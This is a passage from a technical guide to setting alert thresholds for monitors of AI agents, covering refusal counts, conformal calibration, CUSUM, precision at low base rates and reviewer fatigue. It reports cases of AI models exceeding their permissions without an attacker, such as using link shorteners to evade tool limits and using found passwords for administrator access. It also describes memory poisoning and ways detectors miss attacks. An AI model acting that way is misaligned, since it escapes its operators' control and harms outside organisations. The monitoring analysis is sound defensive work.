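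Refusals are counted in whole numbers, so the company cannot adjust this threshold as finely as it could a continuous score. Raising the threshold from 6 to 7 removes nearly three-quarters of the false alarms.

Real refusals are also less independent than the formula assumes. Suppose 1% of the agents also have an expired token each day and retry the same call ten times. Those five agents would exceed all three thresholds. The company would then get about 13 false alarms a day at a threshold of 6, and 5.5 at a threshold of 8, which is ten times the number in the table. Counting the ten retries as one event, or leaving out expired tokens, is better than raising the threshold further because it removes these false alarms without making attacks harder to detect.

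### Severity weights

A refused bank transfer deserves more attention than a refused file search. The company can give each kind of refusal a weight and add up the weights:

score = Σ (weight of each kind × number of refusals of that kind).

Suppose that, of the two innocent refusals a day, 1.6 come from expired tokens and other faults, 0.39 from ordinary tools and 0.01 from sensitive tools, such as bank transfers. These three groups have weights of 0, 1 and 4, and the company raises an alert at a score of 4.

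One refused transfer now triggers an alert, while four refusals are required for ordinary tools. The 500 agents cause about 5.3 false alarms a day, fewer than with the unweighted count at a threshold of 6. The rule catches every refused attempt to use a sensitive tool, but an attacker who tries an ordinary tool once still has less than a 2% chance of triggering an alert.

About five of the 5.3 daily false alarms come from innocent refusals by sensitive tools. Finding out why those refusals happen would help more than adjusting the weights. Cutting them by 90% would reduce the total to about one a day.

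A weight equal to the threshold works like a first-event rule for that kind of call, so the company can combine both rules in one score. However, the weights are judgements, so a tool that nobody thought was sensitive will have a low weight, even if an attacker finds a use for it.

### Separate baselines for different tasks

An average of two refusals a day can hide large differences between agents. Suppose 400 of the 500 process routine payments and have 0.5 innocent refusals a day each, while the other 100 explore unfamiliar systems and have eight. The average is still two, but the number of false alarms is very different:

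| Agents | Innocent refusals per agent per day | False alarms a day, shared threshold of 7 | Separate threshold | False alarms a day, separate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 routine | 0.5 | Almost 0 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 100 exploratory | 8 | 69 | 16 | 0.8 |

With a shared threshold, the company would get 69 false alarms a day instead of the 2.3 it had calculated. Separate thresholds reduce the total to 1.5 and make the rule more sensitive for routine agents. Three extra refusals would raise an alert for a routine agent 39% of the time, compared with 0.2% under the shared threshold. For an exploratory agent with its own threshold, the figure is only 6%, because the attacker's refusals are hard to distinguish from the many innocent ones.

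AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends establishing a baseline for each agent from two to four weeks of data. That may be too short for rare events. A routine agent would have only about seven refusals in two weeks, so the company would get a better estimate by pooling data from agents that do the same job. The guidance also recommends tracking an "escalation rate", but this appears to mean how often an agent hands a task to a person.

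### Attempts without an attacker

An agent may exceed its permissions because it is trying too hard to finish its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour that the company found in its own tests and internal use, with no outside attacker involved:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
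- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. But an attacker who took over an agent might want it to do several of the same things, and the tool-call log could look very similar.

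More serious cases have also occurred without an attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. SecurityWeek reports that in one case the model found a password on an outside system, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and changed account settings. A first-event rule would have correctly stopped the model, but an investigator would have been wrong to treat the alert as proof of a poisoned memory.

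How often this happens depends on the setting. In a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The exercise asked the model to break into a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking, so the rate is weak evidence about agents that process invoices. Serious cases of unauthorised access were rare in the roughly 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million for closer review, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

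Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the October report on milder behaviour gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. The report therefore cannot fill the gap between these figures.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's safety documentation for the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that attempts to get around restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. Permission escalation involving subagents was also below 0.01%. The 500 agents in the example make a million calls a day, so if each call takes one response, a rate of 0.01% would mean 100 events a day in each category. The true rates could be far lower, but these upper limits are too high to show that a first-event rule would produce few alerts. How many alerts the company can handle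 depends on how much work it takes to investigate each one.

To find out why the reader agent tried to make a transfer, an investigator can check whether it had just read an outside document and whether its memory contained an instruction to pay somebody.

### Harm within the agent's permissions

Some of the behaviour in Anthropic's report might leave no refusal in the operator's log. For example, an agent that uses a link-shortening service makes a permitted web request to a permitted address. When an agent gets around a fee on somebody else's website, any refusal is recorded in that website's log.

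A deceived agent may do harm without exceeding its permissions. OWASP lists the misuse of legitimate tools as a separate risk from privilege abuse. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* gives the example of an attacker who tricks an invoice-processing agent into emailing sensitive documents to outsiders. If the agent has permission to send email, this attack does not add to the count of escalation attempts.

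A first-event rule and a count of escalation attempts would also miss the fraudulent payment to account 9038, because the payment agent has permission to make transfers, uses its own token and requests no new privileges.

The count can also fall while the danger grows. If developers get tired of refusals and give every agent access to every tool, almost no calls will be refused, and a deceived reader agent will be able to make transfers itself.

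Narrower permissions have the opposite effect. PointGuard AI recommends credentials limited to one task and a short time, with a separate authorisation check for each action. If the payment agent may pay only accounts in the approved supplier register, the payment service refuses the transfer to 9038 as outside the granted scope, and the company can alert on the first such refusal.

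## Setting alert thresholds and keeping them current

A refused transfer is a yes-or-no event, but most of the other metrics produce a score, and the company has to decide how high a score must be to raise an alert. It usually has few examples of real attacks to guide this choice, so the three most common methods use scores from innocent activity and set the threshold to limit how many of them exceed it.

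### Standard deviations above the mean

MEMSAD flags a new memory entry if its score exceeds μ + κσ, the mean score for harmless entries plus κ standard deviations. Its main tests used κ = 2, but the operator can choose another value. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), κ alone determines the false-positive rate. The table compares the rates predicted by a normal distribution with those *MEMSAD* reports for a memory of 200 entries.

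| κ | False-positive rate, normal distribution | False-positive rate, measured | Detection rate, MINJA | Detection rate, InjecMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 10% | 100% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 5% | 100% | 60% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 0% | 80% | 0% |

Raising κ from 2 to 3 made detection worse and gained nothing, because there were no false alarms left to remove.

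With κ = 2, about 23 in 1,000 harmless entries would score above the threshold if the scores were normally distributed. In a larger test, MEMSAD flagged none of 1,000. Normally distributed scores would have about a one in 10 billion chance of producing that result, so the scores were not normal. MEMSAD set the threshold from only 50 entries, which could have made it too high, but even at 2.5 standard deviations, about six entries would exceed it under a normal distribution. The harmless entries were synthetic notes of seven kinds, and real memories may contain more unusual ones.

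With another embedding model, BGE-Large, the same κ gave a false-positive rate of 8.6% to 13.8%. Raising κ to 2.5 removed these false alarms but lowered the detection rate for InjecMEM from 80% to 60%.

The value κ = 2 therefore does not correspond to any particular false-positive rate, so the company has to measure the rate on its own harmless entries. Cantelli's inequality limits the share of scores above the threshold to 1/(1 + κ²), or 20% for κ = 2, whatever the shape of the distribution, but only if new entries resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

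### A percentile of clean scores

The company can instead choose the false-positive rate directly. It sorts the scores of known innocent cases and sets the threshold so that this share of them lies above it. For a rate of 5% and 1,000 scores, the threshold is the 950th score in ascending order. This method works for score distributions of any shape.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* sets its threshold so that 10% of trusted runs exceed it. Trusted runs are those whose outcome shows they succeeded. The invoice company could similarly use payments that suppliers have confirmed receiving.

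Collecting enough cases is difficult. The study's main test had 64 trusted runs, so about six scored above the threshold for a 10% false-positive rate, but a threshold for a 1% rate would have depended on the single highest score. Chance also matters with larger samples. If the company has 100 innocent scores and sets the threshold so that five are above it, the true false-positive rate will be between about 2.6% and 10.2% nine times out of ten. With 1,000 scores and 50 above the threshold, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

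### Split-conformal calibration

Split-conformal calibration also ranks the scores of innocent cases, but it corrects for sample size, so its guarantee on the false-alarm rate holds even for small samples. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new innocent cases is equally likely.

Suppose the company has scored nine harmless memory entries, the highest at 0.58, and a tenth harmless entry arrives. If the ten entries are exchangeable and no scores are tied, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The new entry therefore has a one-in-ten chance of scoring above 0.58, so a threshold of 0.58 gives a false-positive rate of 10%. This is true regardless of the shape of the score distribution or how good the detector is.

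For N innocent scores and a target rate α, the threshold is the score with the rank

⌈(N + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

in ascending order, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scores and a target of 5%, this is the 95th score. A new innocent score has 100 equally likely positions, five of them above the threshold. The method needs at least 1/α − 1 cases, as *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, points out. That means 19 cases for a 5% rate and 99 for a 1% rate.

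The guarantee applies to whatever unit the company ranks. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) ranks whole runs by their final cumulative score, so the target rate limits the chance of any false alarm during a run. A company could likewise rank sessions by the highest score in each, so that a 5% target would apply to the whole session, even if the agent reads 20 tool outputs.

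"Split" means keeping the calibration cases separate from the detector's training data. *Brain-Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of agents controlled through brain signals, shows why this is necessary. The target was to wrongly accept at most 5% of confirmations. The measured rate was 5.3% with separate calibration data, but 9.1% when the system was also trained on the calibration data.

Sessions from agents in everyday use may not meet the exchangeability requirement. Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that users adapt to earlier responses, tools create feedback loops and model updates change behaviour. Last month's untampered sessions may therefore differ systematically from today's.

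Even a valid guarantee limits only false alarms, not missed failures. *PrefixGuard* (2026) used a conformal threshold with a 10% false-alarm target to warn of agent failures, and 25 of its 48 test runs never raised an alert. Its detector sorts cases into a few risk levels, and in those runs successful tasks reached the highest level so often that alerting even at that level would have exceeded the target. One of the better configurations detected 83.7% of failures, with a false-positive rate of 8.8%.

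### What MemShield's bound covers

Deshmukh and colleagues use split-conformal calibration for the LLM judge in MemShield, their detector of coordinated memory entries. They give this upper limit for a clean batch:

false-positive rate ≤ α + 1/(N + 1).

With α = 0.05 and N = 30 clean batches, the limit is 0.05 + 1/31, or about 8.2%. The paper recommends recalibrating with at least 200 clean batches, which would lower the limit to 5.5% or less.

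The limit covers only the judge, and MemShield's metadata check adds its own false alarms. If that check flags 5% of clean batches, as its 95th-percentile threshold implies, and the judge flags another 8.2%, the total could reach 13.2%. The measured false-alarm rate averaged 9.6% and exceeded 8.2% for three of the four language models. With the Mistral model, the rate was 6.4%, and the metadata check must have caused all of it because the judge never flagged anything.

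The rates that Deshmukh and colleagues report for the individual models contradict their abstract, which describes the complete system as staying within the 8.2% bound.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples and new cases, so the rate can vary between combinations of model, retrieval method and dataset. If the true rate were 9.6% for every combination, chance alone would put about 16 of the 48 above 10%. In fact, 23 were above 10%, which suggests that the true rates differ as well. A company should therefore test the combination it plans to use.

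### Baselines that change over time

An alert threshold that is correct when set can be wrong a few months later. AWS warns that fixed thresholds can miss gradual changes, and that a baseline never updated after deployment will eventually make every day look abnormal. It recommends updating the baseline weekly for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or less often for stable ones.

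Ordinary business events can noticeably increase false alarms. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated a new service, a staff reorganisation and a holiday in a company's security logs. False alarms from detectors that compare activity with a baseline rose from 317 to 393 a day.

Updating the baseline creates a different problem, because it can hide gradual changes. Suppose the average delivery time for approvals, 1.2 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the earlier example, rises by 0.05 seconds a week. After six weeks, it has risen by one standard deviation. A baseline rebuilt every week rises too, so no week looks unusual, whether the cause is a busier network or an attacker gaining influence over a relay.

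To reduce this risk, the method in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) keeps flagged events out of the baseline until somebody has investigated them, then returns only the harmless ones. However, an attacker's activity still enters the baseline if the detector never flags it. The company could also keep a fixed copy of an older, verified baseline and regularly compare the current one with it.

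*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) suggests another safeguard, in which the operator measures the detector's false-positive rate while it updates itself and turns off the updates if the rate exceeds a limit. If the operator uses a fixed set of innocent cases to measure the rate, an attacker's new activity cannot alter the test.

### Adding up small changes

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, detects a lasting change that is too small for any single observation to reveal. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial inspection. It adds up how far observations lie above the baseline:

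Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ − k),

where zᵢ is the observation's distance from the baseline average in standard deviations. The allowance k is usually half the shift that the operator wants to detect. Subtracting it keeps the sum near zero during normal operation. The system raises an alert when C exceeds a limit h. A separate sum can look for decreases.

Suppose a compromised relay adds about 0.3 seconds to every approval from the fourth one in the table onward. The company uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

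| Approval | Delivery time (seconds) | z | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.05 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.47 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.74 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 1.38 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.65 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 1.53 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.44 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 11 | 1.71 | 1.7 | 5.6 |

The eleventh approval raises an alert, although no delivery time was even two standard deviations above the average.

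*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a statistics textbook, compares CUSUM with a fixed threshold of three standard deviations. The table shows the average number of observations before an alert when the data are normally distributed and each method looks for both increases and decreases.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Fixed threshold | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
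| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much sooner than the fixed threshold and raises fewer false alarms, but the fixed threshold is slightly faster for large shifts. According to the chapter, operators often use both.

One false alarm in 465 observations may still be too many, because at 40 approvals an hour it would mean one about every 12 hours. If the company applied CUSUM to hourly averages instead, the interval would be about 19 days. Averaging also reduces random variation, so if delivery times are independent, the company would need only about ten hours to detect a lasting increase as small as 0.05 seconds.

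*SafeDream* (2026) applies the same method to risk scores to detect attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. For each turn, it converts the estimated risk r to log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)), and subtracts the average log-odds for harmless conversations. If that average corresponds to a 10% risk, a turn with a 30% risk adds about 1.35 to the sum. With a limit of 5, four such turns in a row would raise an alert, even if a 30% risk would not justify one by itself.

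### How much history to use

The company also has to decide how many recent observations a baseline should include. If the history is short, a few unusual cases can move the threshold. A longer history makes the threshold more stable, but the threshold may then reflect how the agents used to behave.

*MEMSAD* derives how the best length for its history of recent queries depends on how fast the usual scores drift. If they drift eight times as fast, the best history is a quarter as long, and the threshold's error doubles even with that adjustment. A longer history is better if scores vary more from one case to the next.

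The result gives proportions, not an exact number of queries, and assumes that the scores drift slowly and steadily. A new model or tool can change the scores abruptly, and then even a short history from before the change may be misleading.

### Changes that require recalibration

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how a detector's false-positive rate changes when an operator updates the language model but keeps the old threshold. The detector reads the model's internal activations to find harmful requests. They set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate and made 18 comparisons covering 16 public model updates. The rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

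The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in these comparisons. If an update raises every score by 0.1, the ranking stays the same and so does the AUROC, but many innocent cases may then exceed the threshold. A company that checks only the AUROC after an update could miss a large increase in false alarms.

New tools, prompts and embedding models can also make a threshold out of date. For example, a new tool raised LumiMAS's false-positive rate from 25% to 89%. So can a different model on the other side of the conversation, which lowered a text detector's AUROC from 0.805 to 0.547 in *Structural Baselines*. The company may therefore have to recalibrate even if its own agents have not changed, for example when a supplier starts using another model to write its letters. If the AUROC fell to 0.547, a new threshold would not be enough, because the scores would hardly distinguish good cases from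 bad ones.

The simplest way to recalibrate after a model update is to keep a set of sessions without tampering, score them again with the new model and set a new threshold from those scores. This method returned the false-positive rate to its target in all nine comparisons in the first phase of Shire and Kim's study. Adding a new tool requires fresh examples, because the stored sessions do not include it.

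When harmful prompts made up 1% of the 1,000 stored cases, the new threshold caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. The stored set therefore needs the same protection as the agents' memory, including signatures and a record of where each case came from.

Not all changes come with an announcement. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* recalibrates when the distribution of scores shifts, and suggests measuring this with the population stability index:

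index = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of current and earlier scores in range i. Suppose 70% of last month's scores were low, 25% medium and 5% high, and this month's shares are 55%, 30% and 15%. The index is 0.16, while identical shares would give 0.

A general measure of this kind may lead to many unnecessary recalibrations. Shire and Kim tested another, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Among cases where the false-positive rate had not doubled or halved, it correctly indicated no large change in only 54.3%. A check that estimated the new false-positive rate from the stored innocent cases was correct for 89.8% of the same group, and it flagged 91.8% of the cases with a large change.

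A company cannot tell from innocent cases whether the detection rate has fallen, so it should also keep examples of known attacks and run them through the detector after each update. In another test, an attacker who controlled the model update lowered detection of one of three kinds of harmful prompt in three of five trials, without triggering the AUROC check or the estimated-rate check. Testing the detector on known harmful prompts of all three kinds revealed the drop.

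The company can prepare for changes it knows are coming. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending anomaly decisions after a major change until the detector has learned the new normal behaviour. In security monitoring, this would leave a gap an attacker could use. Signatures and the approved supplier register can cover part of that gap because they do not depend on a statistical baseline. The company could also have employees approve unusual payments until the new threshold is ready.

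### Combining several metrics

The company can raise an alert if any detector flags a case (the any-alarm rule), or only if all of them do. Suppose Detector A has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, Detector B has rates of 60% and 4%, and their decisions are independent for both attacks and innocent cases. The any-alarm rule misses an attack only when both detectors miss it, so its detection rate is 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 92%. The table also shows the possible ranges if the decisions are not independent.

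| Rule | Detection rate, if independent | False-positive rate, if independent | Detection rate, possible range | False-positive rate, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 92% | 8.8% | 80–100% | 5–9% |
| All alarms | 48% | 0.2% | 40–60% | 0–4% |

Multiplying the false-positive rates gives 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2% for the all-alarms rule, but the true rate could be as high as 4%, because innocent events often affect several metrics at once. At the end of the month, for example, the agents send more messages and the network slows down.

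The company can find the true rate by counting how often both detectors flag the same known innocent case. Suppose Detector A flags 50 of 1,000 innocent approvals, Detector B flags 40, and 20 of those are flagged by both. The all-alarms rule then has a false-positive rate of 2%, ten times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying the detectors' separate rates. The any-alarm rule flags 50 + 40 − 20 = 70 approvals, or 7%.

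LLM judges are also unlikely to be independent. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a study of how agents reuse what they have learned, notes that language models' errors are correlated. Two judges may therefore accept the same plausible false account number. Conformal tests that share calibration data are not independent either. *GridAnchor* (2026), which checks the claims of agents running power grids, uses a correction that allows for this dependence.

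The false-positive rate of the any-alarm rule is at most the sum of the individual detectors' rates, whether or not the detectors are independent. To keep the total for ten detectors within 5%, for example, the company can allow each detector 0.5%. Calibrating a detector to that rate with the split-conformal method takes at least 199 innocent cases.

Another option is to add up the scores and set one threshold for the total. *Structural Baselines* standardizes each metric using its mean and standard deviation on trusted runs, then adds the results with equal weight. It sets the threshold from the trusted runs' totals. Because those totals reflect how the metrics vary together, the method does not have to assume that the metrics are independent.

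Using labelled failures to choose the weights raised the AUROC only from 0.859 to 0.862. In a stricter test that never compared a trusted run with itself, the combined score reached 0.813, compared with 0.787 for the best single metric.

Combining signals into a total score can also make a detector less sensitive to harmless changes. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a method that combines signals and gives rare ones more weight raised 30 false alarms a day before the business changes and 35 after them. One new signal was not enough to trigger an alert. However, one measure of the method's detection rate fell from 49% to 44%. Combining signals also does not guarantee fewer alerts, since another combined method produced about 700 false alarms a day.

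Exact checks, such as signature verification, should stay outside the total score so that a normal length and delivery time cannot offset an invalid signature. The payment agent can immediately refuse any approval with an invalid signature, and the statistical scores determine which of the other approvals an employee should examine.

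## The cost of false alarms

As attacks become rarer, precision falls, and employees who review alerts spend more of their time on innocent activity.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose attackers have tampered with a share π of a company's N sessions. A detector with detection rate d and false-positive rate f raises Nπd true alerts and N(1 − π)f false ones. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

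precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

If a system runs 10,000 sessions a day and 1% of them are attacks, there are 100 attacks and 9,900 benign sessions. A detector that catches every attack but has a false-positive rate of 24.7% also raises about 2,445 false alerts, so its precision is 100 / 2,545, or 3.9%. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it raises about 10 false alerts and its precision is 91%.

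The table gives the precision of a detector that catches every attack.

| False-positive rate | 1 attack in 100 sessions | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.7% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 91.0% | 50.0% | 9.1% |

If one session in 10,000 contains an attack, even the best detector in the table raises ten false alerts for each real one. For at least half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate can be no higher than about the prevalence of attacks.

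The 24.7% rate is the lower of the two averages Leong measured for a memory retrieval followed by a send. Leong's ceiling of 3.85% comes from the same formula with a detection rate of 98%, so perfect detection would barely raise it. With the higher average, 57.6%, and one attack in 1,000 sessions, Leong calculates about 588 alerts for every real attack.

In 2000, Stefan Axelsson described this problem, the base-rate fallacy, in computer intrusion detection. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), the fallacy is still a main cause of alert fatigue.

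Published tests of agent detectors rarely reveal the problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* examined eleven evaluations, in which attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. None of them varied that share. The study then calculated how its own detectors would perform if 2% of sessions were attacks:

| Detector | AUROC | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
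|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 203 | 7.6% |
| Neural network reading the order of calls | 0.936 | 58 | 23.8% |

Precision also depended on which innocent sessions the test included. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary innocent sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are innocent sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. Its precision would be 11.7% if all innocent sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A company whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work can expect precision closer to 3.9%.

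### What a false alert costs

If an employee needs ten minutes to review an alert, the 2,545 alerts in the first example take 424 hours a day, which is full-time work for 53 people. The 110 alerts at a false-positive rate of 0.1% take about 18 hours.

Other costs depend on how the system responds to an alert.

| Response | Cost if the alert is false |
|---|---|
| Log the case | Storage, and somebody's time if they read the entry |
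| Ask an LLM judge | Extra model calls and a short delay |
| Withhold a memory | The agent works without a true fact |
| Hold a payment for an employee | Staff time and a later payment |
| Refuse the payment | An unpaid supplier until somebody repeats the approval |
| Isolate the agent | All of the agent's work waits |

If a false alarm isolates a payment agent that handles 40 approvals an hour, two hours of isolation delays 80 payments. Wrongly withholding a memory does less harm, but the company may never notice the loss because the agent answers without it. Asking an LLM judge is not always a good alternative. In the *MIRROR* tests, an LLM judge used 35 times as many tokens as the undefended system on one framework and blocked up to 44.2% of benign outputs on another.

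### When reviewers stop reading

The survey of alert screening defines alert fatigue by three measurements: the share of alerts nobody investigates, the false-positive rate, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. Fatigue occurs when at least one of them exceeds what the organisation can tolerate.

Recent figures on the first measurement come mostly from surveys that security vendors paid for. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports on a Ponemon Institute study, sponsored by the vendor Crogl, in which the average organisation had seven people to handle 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. If all seven worked eight hours a day on nothing else, they would have about two minutes per investigated alert.

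Another vendor, Prophet Security, surveyed 250 security professionals. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports that their teams left 28% of alerts uninvestigated, and that 60% of respondents said such an alert had later become a serious incident. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) notes that the median organisation in that survey had only about 100 alerts a day, while a few very large ones pulled the mean close to 1,000. An average of several thousand alerts a day may therefore be typical of few companies.

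*Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (Security Boulevard, 2025) reports an average of 14.1 hours a week spent on false positives, based on a survey for the vendor Illumio. All these figures are respondents' own estimates, and the sponsors sell products that promise to reduce the workload. The surveys all report that many alerts go unread, but they are weak evidence of exactly how many.

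Unread alerts can make a sensitive detector worse than a less sensitive one. Suppose employees can review 300 alerts a day and choose them at random. A threshold that catches all 100 attacks with a false-positive rate of 5% produces 595 alerts, so the employees find about 50 attacks. A higher threshold that catches only 80 attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1%, produces 179 alerts, so the employees can review them all and find all 80 attacks. Reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first would reduce the difference, but only if real attacks tend to score higher than false alarms.

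Tests with software developers measured the decline in attention more directly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asked users to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people gradually stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Users accept 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are probably harmless.

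Anthropic tested how well people recognised dangerous commands. The website Hyrax reports that participants blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), and that their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall during a session. Anthropic was making the case for this classifier. The developer Simon Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

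Fatigue explains only part of the result, since people missed more than four-fifths of dangerous commands even at the start. People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, and Hyrax infers from this that they read plans carefully but click through individual requests. The invoice company might likewise get better human review if it grouped related alerts into one case instead of asking about each message.

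### Weighing the cost of acting against the cost of waiting

*Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification*, a study from 2008, applies a general rule to security alerts: choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a case has probability p of being an attack. A response costs C if the case is innocent and saves S if it is an attack. The response is worthwhile if pS is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

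p > C / (C + S).

If the response prevents the whole loss, S is the cost of missing the attack. Suppose a fraudulent transfer would cost the invoice company $10,000. Logging a suspicious payment costs 10 cents and saves $500 on average, because the record improves the chance of recovering the money. Blocking an innocent payment costs $200 in staff time and late fees.

| Response | Cost if innocent | Saving if an attack | Worthwhile above |
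|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $0.10 | $500 | 0.02% |
| Block | $200 | $10,000 | 2.0% |

These thresholds are probabilities, and a detector's score usually is not one. The company can convert a score by comparing how often it occurs in attacks and in innocent cases:

p / (1 − p) = π / (1 − π) × (share of attacks with this score / share of innocent cases with this score).

Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a payment gets a score that is 20 times as common among fraudulent payments as among innocent ones. The probability that this payment is fraudulent is then only 0.2%. Logging it costs 10 cents and saves an average of $1, while blocking it would save an average of $20 but cost almost $200. The company should therefore log the payment and let it through.

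If a score is 1,000 times as common among attacks as among innocent payments, a payment with that score has a 9.1% probability of being an attack. Blocking it saves an average of $909 and costs an average of $182, so the company should block such payments even though more than nine in ten are innocent. For a payment of $300, however, the company should block only if the probability exceeds 40%.

A response between logging and blocking changes the calculation. Suppose an employee can call the supplier on a phone number the company already has, which costs $15 and saves $9,500 if the payment is fraudulent. The best response is now the one with the largest expected saving after costs:

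| Probability of an attack | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.02% | None |
| 0.02% to 0.17% | Log |
| 0.17% to 27% | Call the supplier |
| Above 27% | Block |

The phone call raises the threshold for blocking from 2% to 27%, because it prevents nearly as much loss as blocking and costs much less. The same approach could work for memories. The company could label a slightly suspicious entry, quarantine a more suspicious one until somebody checks it, and isolate the agent only if it has strong evidence that an attacker controls the agent.

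The rule depends on accurate estimates. If attacks are ten times rarer than the company assumes, most of the probabilities above are about ten times too high. The rule also treats each alert separately, although a false alert makes reviewers less attentive to the next one. A phone call would therefore cost more than $15 if the employee had already made 50 that day.

### How much does a reported zero prove?

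A detector that raised no false alarms in a test may still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the true rate is f and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n innocent cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Karamchandani and colleagues found no false alarms among 326 harmless records, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.9% (or 1.2% by the stricter formula given earlier for Leong's tests). A rate of 0.9% would mean about 90 false alarms per 10,000 harmless records. If 1% of records were attacks, a detector with that rate that caught every attack would have a precision of about 52%, compared with 100% if it never raised a false alarm. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless records without a false alarm.

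*What Standard Evaluations Hide* reports such results more carefully by including a lower limit. One of its detectors flagged none of 825 innocent sessions. At 2% prevalence, the study gives that detector's precision as 100%, with a lower limit of 77.1%.

These limits assume independent cases, but repeated steps from one task tend to produce the same result. Of the 326 records, 300 came from just three agents. If n cases come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group, they are worth about as much as

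n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent cases. If the 326 records came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.25, they would be worth 100 independent cases. The upper limit would then be about 3%, or 300 false alerts in 10,000 innocent cases.

Leong's data show how large the difference can be, although they concern retrievals of poisoned examples, not false alarms. In 141 successful attacks in which the framework inserted a poisoned example, the agent never retrieved the poison with a logged tool call. Treating the attacks as independent gives an upper limit of 2.7% on the rate of such retrievals. But the attacks came from only nine distinct scenarios, three of which supplied 90 of them.

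| Correlation within a scenario | Equivalent independent cases | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 141 | 2.7% |
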